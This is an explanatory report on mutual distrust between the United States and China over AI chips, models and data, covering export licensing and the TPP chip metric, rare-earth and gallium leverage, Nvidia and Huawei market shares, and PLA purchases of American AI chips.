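# Mutual distrust between the United States and China over AI chips, models and data

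## The chips, models and data that pass between the two countries

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each relies on the other for some of what it needs to develop AI. Chinese companies train and run models on American-designed chips, American industry needs rare-earth metals that China refines, and people in each country use models and apps from the other. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips Chinese buyers can get. The Chinese government has responded with its own export controls and warnings against American chips. Neither government can fully check what the other does with the goods, software and data that pass between them.

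Relations between the two leaders are warmer than trade between their countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, who met on 19 November 2026 for the third time that year. On the same day, a new American rule against renting AI chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad took effect.

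### One chip, from design to rental

The H200 is an AI chip, a processor used to train AI models, which means working out their numerical settings from data, and to run them afterwards. Nvidia, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs it but owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), named as the processor's manufacturer in the hardware listing *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, prints Nvidia's design onto silicon. Only a few companies can make such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), because the chips hold billions of transistors and require some of the most sophisticated manufacturing equipment available.

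The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Specialised manufacturers, mostly in South Korea, make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory and can move 4.8 terabytes of data a second. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that it is otherwise the same chip as its predecessor, the H100, but Nvidia reports that it runs Llama 2, a mid-sized language model, 1.9 times as fast. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into a single component. ABC News lists packaging and memory among the things in short supply.

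Nvidia's partners mount four or eight H200s in a server. Each chip can draw 700 watts, so an eight-chip server may need 5.6 kilowatts for its AI chips alone. A data centre holds hundreds or thousands of these servers and connects them so that they can work on one task.

Many data centres rent out their chips by remote access. A customer in another country opens an account, sends a program and data over the network and collects the results. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that came under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. An H200 chip may therefore be designed in California, made in Taiwan, owned by a Singaporean company and used by someone in Hangzhou. Customs officers would not learn who uses it, because the chip does not move when it is rented.

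### Export licences and the measure of a chip

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given country or company, or for a given use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The "foreign direct product" rule extends its authority to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so BIS can control many chips that never enter the United States, including chips made in Taiwan.

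Exporters can sell a chip that requires a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved direct sales of the H200 to China from a "presumption of denial" to "case-by-case" review. BIS previously started from refusal, which the applicant had to overcome, and now weighs each application on its facts. Among other conditions, the exporter must have an independent American laboratory confirm what the chips can do, and must list the remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

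To decide which chips need a licence, BIS has to measure them. Its yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the trillions of operations per second listed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can generally do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the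 bit length offsets this difference. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200. A footnote in the datasheet (Nvidia, 2023) says this is "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips work when half of the numbers in a calculation are zero. BIS counts only the dense rate, without the shortcut, which is half as high, or about 990 trillion. Multiplying 990 by 16, the number of bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800. Halving the 8-bit figure of 3,958 trillion and multiplying by 8 gives the same result.

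The H200 scores more than three times the 2023 threshold of 4,800 for the most tightly controlled chips, but stays below the 2026 rule's limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review. The measure can also be summed across chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's account of the November rule, gives a threshold of 12 million for data centres that serve Chinese companies, equal to roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

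TPP does not account for memory, so the H100 and the H200 have the same score, although the H200's memory makes it nearly twice as fast at some tasks. BIS has partly addressed this by also limiting memory bandwidth.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Companies use these chips to make models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to turn a question into an answer. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider receives whatever the user types and can read and keep it, subject to its own promises and the laws that bind it. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. A hospital that runs one on its own machines does not send its patients' records to anyone, provided that the software around the model does not pass them on.

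DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models both as published weights and through its own app. People who use the app send their data to DeepSeek, but those who use the same weights through an American cloud company send their data to that company, and DeepSeek need not see any of it. Who sees the data therefore depends much more on whose computer the model runs on than on the model's nationality.

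A developer such as DeepSeek cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, or find out what they do with them. But users cannot tell just by running a model on their own computers whether its developer trained a fault or bias into the parameters. This worry is separate from the one about data.

Renting chips may also expose a Chinese company's data. A company that trains on H200s in Singapore puts its data, and perhaps an unreleased model, on machines that another firm runs.

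### Weaponized interdependence and the three fears

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that trade of this kind, which many scholars once saw as a reason for calm, also gives some states new means of coercion. The paper treats the world economy as a network of nodes (banks, firms, machines) and the ties between them. Such a network becomes lopsided as it grows, because newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many connections, the operators of central nodes learn more from their traffic, and centralised systems are cheaper to run. Most exchange eventually passes through a few hubs, which companies built for profit without considering statecraft.

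A hub still lies within some government's reach, and Farrell and Newman describe two ways that government can use it. It can cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

A government can use a hub to gather information or cut other countries off only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to give the order. The United States and its allies could obtain records from SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, and could have banks shut out of it. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no institution for cutting other countries off. For AI chips, it can do this through export licensing.

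Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, theorists of interdependence, had expected many hubs, mutual dependence, and imbalances that shrink over time. Nye also argued that states entangled with each other hesitate to attack because they would also hurt themselves. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs become entrenched, at least in the short to medium term, though they exempt goods with many sellers and no shared infrastructure from this claim.

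Events since 2019 have not fully vindicated either side. In June 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch", as Farrell recounts in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Farrell and Newman concluded in *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) that the United States was learning what it is like to have its own methods used against it. Chokepoints still exist, and dependence turned out to be mutual because China had one too. They remain rare. Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to control one, and counts Nvidia's AI chips and China's rare-earth refining among the few that qualify.

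The chokepoint effect creates a fear of being cut off. A Chinese developer can keep using the chips it has, but its next model may depend on chips it has not yet bought. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how Washington halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made to comply with American limits, and allowed them again three months later. A buyer who has been through that will plan for another halt even while deliveries continue. American manufacturers have the same reason to worry about rare earths.

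The panopticon effect creates the fear of being watched. The provider of a hosted model can see what its customers send. The operator of a rented data centre may be able to see its customers' data too, and a government with authority over either company may be able to demand that data. Beijing also suspects the chips themselves, and in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access.

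Farrell and Newman do not name the fear of misuse, but a gap between the two effects they describe explains it. Banks use SWIFT repeatedly, so whoever controls it can watch the traffic and block the next message. Nvidia sells each chip once, and afterwards the government that could have blocked the sale can no longer see what the chip computes or recall it. The US government particularly fears that chips sold for business will serve the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. BIS justified its 2022 controls by citing the use of such chips in developing weapons and surveillance systems. Owners of hosted models have a similar problem, because they can refuse a customer but may not notice one who is collecting answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation.

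These fears conflict. A seller who wants to rule out misuse needs some way to monitor the chip after the sale and to stop it, but the buyer sees these as ways to be watched and cut off. The theory describes only what a government could do with a hub, so we need evidence to determine whether Washington or Beijing has done it, or would.

### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.
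- **25 October 2023:** BIS publishes wider controls, with TPP as the measure of a chip.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory to the controls.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model.
- **4 April 2025:** China begins to require export licences for seven rare earths.
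- **April 2025:** The United States halts sales of the H20 to China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **June 2025:** Washington announces a "framework deal" with China.
- **July 2025:** The United States lets H20 sales resume.
- **31 July 2025:** The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, summons Nvidia.
- **August 2025:** Washington announces a 15 per cent fee on the resumed chip sales, as Becher reports.
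- **29 September 2025:** BIS extends its company blacklists to the affiliates of listed firms.
- **9 October 2025:** China announces much broader rare-earth controls.
- **30 October 2025:** Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and agree on a trade truce.
- **November 2025:** BIS suspends the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026; China suspends its October controls.
- **December 2025:** Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States.
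- **15 January 2026:** BIS opens H200 exports to case-by-case review.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **May 2026:** BIS confirms that chip licensing covers Chinese-headquartered firms in any country, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Washington; by now they have extended the truce to 10 January 2027.
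- **Mid-November 2026:** Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive after leaks about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive; he regains the post within the month.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS files its rule on remote access, which takes effect three days later.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- **23 November 2026:** The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities, Rhodium Group reports.
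- **29 November 2026:** The White House adviser Kevin Hassett says that controls will tighten if officials confirm that some of the most advanced chips reached China, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.
- **3 December 2026:** Huang answers questions about chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee.

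## What each country needs from the other

Chinese AI companies want more computing power than Chinese factories can supply, while American manufacturers rely on metals and cheap components that come largely from China. Neither need alone gives the other country's government much power, because a buyer with large stockpiles or another supplier can withstand a threat to cut off supply. Stockpiles and substitutes therefore matter as much as market share.

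### China's side: chips, memory, machines and software

Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market before the export controls of 2022, according to an interview with Jensen Huang quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By 2025, its share was about 40 per cent, according to an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein in the same article. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company whose Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative, had roughly the same share.

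Estimates of Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2026 differ widely. Bernstein forecast that it would fall to about 8 per cent over the year. The market research firm IDC counted shipments from January to June and found 678,000 chips from Nvidia, or 34 per cent, and 572,000 from Huawei, or 28 per cent (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Together, these five Chinese suppliers had 47 per cent, and IDC tracked six smaller ones as well. This is consistent with the finding in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) that Chinese makers had passed half of their home market.

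| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 controls | about 95% | not given | Huang's statement |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein's estimate |
| January to June 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC's count of chips shipped |
| All of 2026 | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein's forecast |

It is unclear which Nvidia chips IDC counted. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), reports that IDC did not say whether its total includes the B200 and B300, advanced Blackwell chips that Washington does not allow into China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first licensed H200s arrived only in August, so they cannot account for the total.

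Counting chips also ignores differences in how powerful they are. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who wants tighter controls, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. His testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. The American figure was 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be between 1 and 2 per cent of that.

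IDC's later count allows a rough check. If all 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in six months had been its best model, and the B300 is five to eight times as powerful, they would have equalled 70,000 to 115,000 B300s. At that pace, Huawei's total for the year would be 2 to 3 per cent of the American figure. Huawei may therefore have beaten the estimate, but it remains far behind. The quality of each chip is disputed. Analysts told the Associated Press that the Ascend 950 series roughly matches the H200 by some measures, but Feith puts one version, the 950PR, behind Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

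Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. No Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), and Huawei does not name the source of the memory it ships under its own brand. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that American rules bar from selling it to China. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves, and a broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit had risen within a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers, but rising prices for finished products also suggest that memory is scarce. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic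 Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that Cambricon and two smaller rivals also raised their prices.

According to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei nevertheless brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months in September, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand.

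China needs machines to make more chips. The most advanced chip factories print their patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using equipment that only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to Feith, American coordination with the Dutch since 2019 has kept these machines out of China. Chinese factories still buy large volumes of less advanced equipment, along with parts and servicing, from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from American companies that ship from plants abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists equipment among the parts of the supply chain that remain open, together with materials, older chip technology, open-source technology and the training of Chinese staff.

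Engineers also need software to lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work before a factory makes it. Chinese designers get most of this software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens, a German company whose chip-software business is based in the United States. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell tools for parts of the job, but their tools do not yet cover everything needed to design an advanced chip.

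### America's side: metals, old chips and server parts

China is a major source for 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026). *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* uses the agency's figures to report that China supplies 70 per cent of American rare-earth imports, 55 per cent of antimony imports and nearly half of graphite imports. Manufacturers use rare earths in magnets and electronics, and graphite in batteries. The Northern Miner's *US mineral supply vulnerable to China chokehold* reports that the United States imports all the natural graphite, gallium and yttrium (a rare earth) it uses.

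Gallium goes into chips that handle radio signals, light and high power. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, the raw metal that producers recover mostly while processing aluminium ore (Schnebele, *Gallium*, USGS, 2026). The United States seems to depend less on China for germanium, which goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. Belgium provides 41 per cent of US germanium imports and China 23 per cent (USGS, *Germanium*, 2026).

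Lists of import sources can hide where a metal was first produced. China supplied 18 per cent of American gallium metal imports from 2021 to 2024, while Canada supplied 28 per cent and Germany 16 per cent. But neither Canada nor Germany produced primary gallium in those years, so their companies must have been recycling scrap or passing on metal from elsewhere. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) similarly reports that rare-earth shipments to the United States from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia derive from materials produced in Australia, China and other countries.

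American companies know even less about the origin of their older-generation chips, the simple, cheap ones that control brakes, power supplies and displays. In January 2024 BIS sent manufacturers a survey, and 97 companies with combined annual revenue of nearly $3 trillion replied. BIS's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* found that 44 per cent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned factories, and only 17 per cent could say they did not. A chip rarely shows who made it, and most Chinese-made chips reach American buyers through American or European companies that design chips and hire a factory to make them.

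BIS estimated that two thirds of the companies' products, by revenue, contained at least one Chinese-made chip. But these made up only 2.8 per cent of all the chips by number and 1.3 per cent by value. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, of which about 48 would be Chinese-made if the 2.8 per cent share applied. BIS called this use pervasive but shallow. That describes spending fairly but could mislead about risk, because a carmaker cannot deliver a car that lacks one of the 48. American suppliers knew of no other available factory for 31 per cent of the chips they had made in Chinese-owned factories, and already used a second factory elsewhere for another 41 per cent.

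The servers that hold AI chips have Chinese parts too. China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, the boards that chips are mounted on, and the United States makes about 4 per cent. Victory Giant, a company in Guangdong, supplies boards for Nvidia's AI servers. Innolight and Eoptolink, also Chinese, are among the largest makers of the optical modules that carry data between servers. Some of these suppliers have built plants in Southeast Asia, which protects American buyers against a border closure but not against an order from Beijing to the parent company.

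### How dependence becomes leverage

A government can exploit a buyer's dependence on a good by withholding it, or threatening to, until the buyer makes a concession. Whether the buyer concedes depends first on how concentrated the supply is. If other producers can fill the orders, the buyer pays more and carries on. The right measure of concentration is the supplier's share of world production rather than its share of the buyer's imports, since a Canadian trader who resells Chinese gallium cannot make up for gallium that China withholds.

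The buyer's stockpiles of metal determine how long its factories can keep running after supplies end, and so how long its government has to negotiate. A factory uses up its gallium, so a production line can close within months, whereas an AI developer can keep using the chips it already has.

How long the harm lasts depends on how long it takes to replace the supplier. Building a refinery or a chip factory takes years. Even if another company already makes a suitable part, a carmaker has to test it before putting it in a braking system.

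The seller must also know who ends up with the good. If China bans sales to the United States but not to Japan, a Japanese trader can resell the good to American buyers. Export licences help with this, because a government can require applicants to name their customers and describe what the product is for. Officials can also use this information to learn who depends most on their country's exports.

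Gallium shows how the quantities fit together. American users held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025 and consumed 19,000 kilograms that year, by Schnebele's figures:

3,400 ÷ 19,000 × 12 = 2.1 months of stock

The United States has not produced primary gallium since 1987. In November 2025 the US Department of War awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana to recover gallium from industrial waste. If all imports stopped today and a plant large enough to meet American needs took three years to build, users would need 57,000 kilograms in that time but have 3,400 in stock, a shortfall of 53,600. If they could buy all the primary gallium produced outside China, about 9,000 kilograms a year, their stocks would last four months and the shortfall would be 26,600 kilograms.

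The three-year wait is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With a two-month stock, even a one-year wait would leave factories idle for most of the year.

At the 2025 average import price of $580 a kilogram, the missing 53,600 kilograms of gallium would cost about $31 million, a small sum compared with the $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals that the Trump administration has announced plans for. Such a purchase would push the price up, and it would not replace the gallium arsenide wafers that American companies import ready-made, at about eight times the value of the metal. Countries such as Germany, Kazakhstan and South Korea also have idle capacity for around 100,000 kilograms a year. China's hold on gallium therefore depends less on geology or cost than on other countries having stopped production and American users keeping little in reserve.

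### What happened when supply stopped

In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. By the measures above, the United States was in a strong position. The three companies dominated the supply, Chinese rivals were years from matching them, and the sellers knew who their customers were because they provide updates and support. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services. But designers there could keep using software they had already installed, at least for a time. The sellers also stood to lose revenue, since China brought in about 16 per cent of Synopsys's annual total and 12 per cent of Cadence's.

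BIS lifted the requirement in early July, after about five weeks, under the framework deal of June 2025. Washington had in effect traded its restriction on chip design software for China's agreement to approve more exports of rare earths. The halt was too short to show how badly a longer one would have hurt Chinese chip design.

China had gained its side of that bargain in April, when it began to require licences for seven rare earths. The disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). On 9 October 2025 Beijing went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export foreign-made goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the goods' value. Officials would examine applications case by case when the goods were for making advanced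 chips or for AI with potential military uses. The rules resembled the American foreign direct product rule.

Most of the October rules never took effect. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, and in the truce of 30 October each side agreed to suspend its newest controls. The United States suspended its affiliates rule, which Feith says the administration shelved after Beijing threatened retaliation. The truce also covered tariffs, soybeans and the chemicals used to make fentanyl, so it is impossible to say how much the rare-earth threat alone achieved. It is also unclear whether Beijing could have enforced a 0.1 per cent threshold. Companies that cannot tell who made the chips in their own products would have struggled to trace the metals inside them. But a company that feared losing its supply might have applied for a licence anyway, and told Beijing who its suppliers and customers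 were.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, began in the same weeks. Nexperia makes simple chips costing a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block the company's decisions, citing fears that Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. Four days later Beijing barred exports from Nexperia's operations in China, where the company packages about 70 per cent of the chips it makes in Europe. Before the end of October Honda was cutting production in North America, and other carmakers warned of stoppages. Beijing began to exempt civilian orders in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

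Nexperia's case does not fit Fishman's view that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint, because other companies make similar chips. Carmakers held small stocks and could not approve replacements quickly, which was enough to cause trouble for a few weeks. The trouble would probably not have lasted a year, because by then they could have switched. Small stocks can create leverage where concentration is moderate, but that leverage fades much sooner than leverage from a near monopoly.

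In December 2024 Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. China controlled almost all primary gallium, and American users had only two months of stock. The ban remained in force until November 2025, yet American gallium imports rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to an estimated 25,000 in 2025. The average price rose by about 30 per cent.

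Primary producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms that year. Some of the rest may have come from recycled scrap, old stocks, or China after the ban ended, but some Chinese metal probably reached the United States through other countries. Beijing had forbidden such resale, but the rule was hard to enforce because China could not easily see who the end user was. America's annual imports would fit on two lorries, and a Chinese official cannot recognise Chinese gallium once somebody has refined it again.

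Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 for one year. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in place throughout. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

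An American buyer may reasonably read the suspension differently. The truce expires on 10 January, and if talks fail, Beijing can let the ban return 17 days later by taking no action. A two-month suspension is also too short for a company to rely on for an annual contract. Buyers have good reason to build up stocks while they can, and larger stocks would reduce the harm from a renewed ban.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

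Nvidia and some American officials argue that the United States should keep selling AI chips to China because Chinese dependence on them gives it leverage. Huang has repeatedly complained that export controls force Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

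The argument for continuing to sell Nvidia's chips to China relies on software as well as hardware. Developers program Nvidia's processors with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on Nvidia's hardware, so a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of its code. While Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers, less revenue for research and fewer people finding faults in its tools. If Washington stops the sales, companies will have to make a costly switch they would otherwise have put off, and will then have little reason to return.

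Critics such as Feith reply that chips sold today help Chinese companies train better models now, whatever happens to Huawei. They doubt that sales would slow China's own chip industry. Beijing built up high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric cars without being provoked by comparable American controls, and it wanted self-reliance in chips before the 2022 controls. Feith also rejects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as a measure of success, because Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips to build models and cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries.

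Chinese buyers' behaviour after Washington relented counts against the case for selling. BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, but none of the chips had reached China by April. The first deliveries came in August, and each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Beijing decides on these imports, and by then it was steering companies towards domestic chips. Chinese officials had reportedly taken Lutnick's remark as an insult. Announcing a plan to make another country dependent makes the plan less likely to work, and a reversal like the one over the H20 weakens it further.

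Chinese companies still seem to depend on Nvidia. Li reports that Nvidia continues to lead in training China's most advanced models, and smugglers find customers for its chips. The lock-in Huang describes is therefore real, but it affects developers, while the government, which wants to escape it, decides whether to import the chips.

The record of Chinese chipmakers is harder to interpret. Nine of the 11 that IDC tracked shipped more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. This supports Huang's claim that the controls gave his rivals an opening. Feith's examples show that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance without the controls, but not that it would have moved as fast while Nvidia held 95 per cent of the market. But Huawei's growth did not make up for Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer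 chips than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 272,000 more, and its chips were weaker.

Huawei is short of memory and factory capacity. Its prices are rising and it cannot meet its orders, so it can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. An imported H200 therefore mostly adds to China's total computing power. If Huawei were short of customers, each H200 sold in China would instead take a sale from it and slow its progress. On the evidence of 2026, the critics' argument about chips is stronger.

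They may not keep it. Once Chinese factories can make enough memory and processors, Huawei will have to compete for buyers, and Nvidia's sales could then hold Huawei back, as Huang describes. The machines that Chinese factories still buy abroad will affect how soon that happens, which is why Feith thinks controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than those on finished chips.

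## Whether American chips serve the Chinese military

The American case for keeping AI chips from civilian buyers in China depends on four claims: the PLA wants AI; good AI requires advanced chips; Chinese companies and universities pass on to the PLA either the chips or the models they train on them; and the PLA can then do things in a war that it otherwise could not. If any of these claims is wrong, the military argument against selling to a Chinese internet company is much weaker.

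Most of the public evidence consists of tenders, in which PLA units invite companies to bid for a contract. A tender is good evidence of what a unit wanted, but it does not show that anyone delivered the goods or that they worked.

### What the PLA wants AI for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Its authors, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the tenders with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

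One PLA unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to predict unrest from news and social media, ways to detect American ships and submarines, and tools to make deepfakes. Many wanted systems to help commanders make decisions, perhaps because the PLA distrusts its officers' judgement.

The PLA clearly wants AI, but the study cannot show how much it has. Most of the contracts were small, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapons system, though the researchers had no access to classified documents, where such orders would more likely appear. The tenders have since gone offline and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers have to ask for the sources.

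### Training a large model and running a small one

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, the model underlying R1. It used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed at the arithmetic used in training.

Compare that with a tender that McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes, and two H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it. Sixteen would let the laboratory serve many users or adapt the models to its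 own data. But if it tried to train V3 from scratch on them, it would need:

2,790,000 ÷ 16 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 20 years

Weapons often need even less computing power. A drone that identifies a vehicle on camera can run a small vision model on a small processor. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, favours tighter controls but concedes that several military uses, particularly in computer vision, do not necessarily require advanced chips. Landship, a Chinese company that fits AI systems to military vehicles, advertises software that finds targets in satellite images and runs on Huawei's chips. Command systems need more computing power. Bresnick says that combining feeds from many sensors, running language models and supporting decisions all require advanced computing. A command post still needs far fewer chips than a company training a leading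 model.

Washington therefore has little hope of stopping the PLA from running models. It can do more to slow the training of new ones, which the PLA largely leaves to civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick know of no government project that matches the models of China's leading commercial developers. These developers have depended on foreign hardware. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that over 90 per cent of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. American chips probably help the PLA more when civilian companies train models on them than when the PLA buys them for itself.

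### American chips in PLA purchase records

The PLA was buying American AI chips before the controls began. CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in 2022, examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. CSET noted that the companies might not have known where their products were going.

A larger collection of procurement records shows that demand for American chips continued after the United States restricted them. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a chip model. The A100, which Washington has restricted since 2022, appears in 177 of them and the H100 in 58. Some of the A100 records may predate the restrictions, but requests for the H100 continued after BIS widened its controls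 in October 2023.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA institution that the United States blacklisted in 2015, awarded the largest contract, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), for a cluster of 474 servers. That is about $116,000 per server, which would be a high price for a server without AI chips.

WireScreen's title overstates what the records prove, since they do not show whether restricted chips reached the military, as The Wire China points out. The case of Sitonholy, a Tianjin company, comes closer to proof. In 2022, when it was an "elite partner" of Nvidia, it won a contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit. Two years later the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, but nobody has shown publicly that it fulfilled the contract.

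Some of these buyers wanted the chips for work other than AI. In January 2024 a cyber unit asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that the records also include units working on simulations of nuclear explosions. AI chips are good at these tasks because they do many calculations in parallel, so they could help the PLA even if its AI projects failed.

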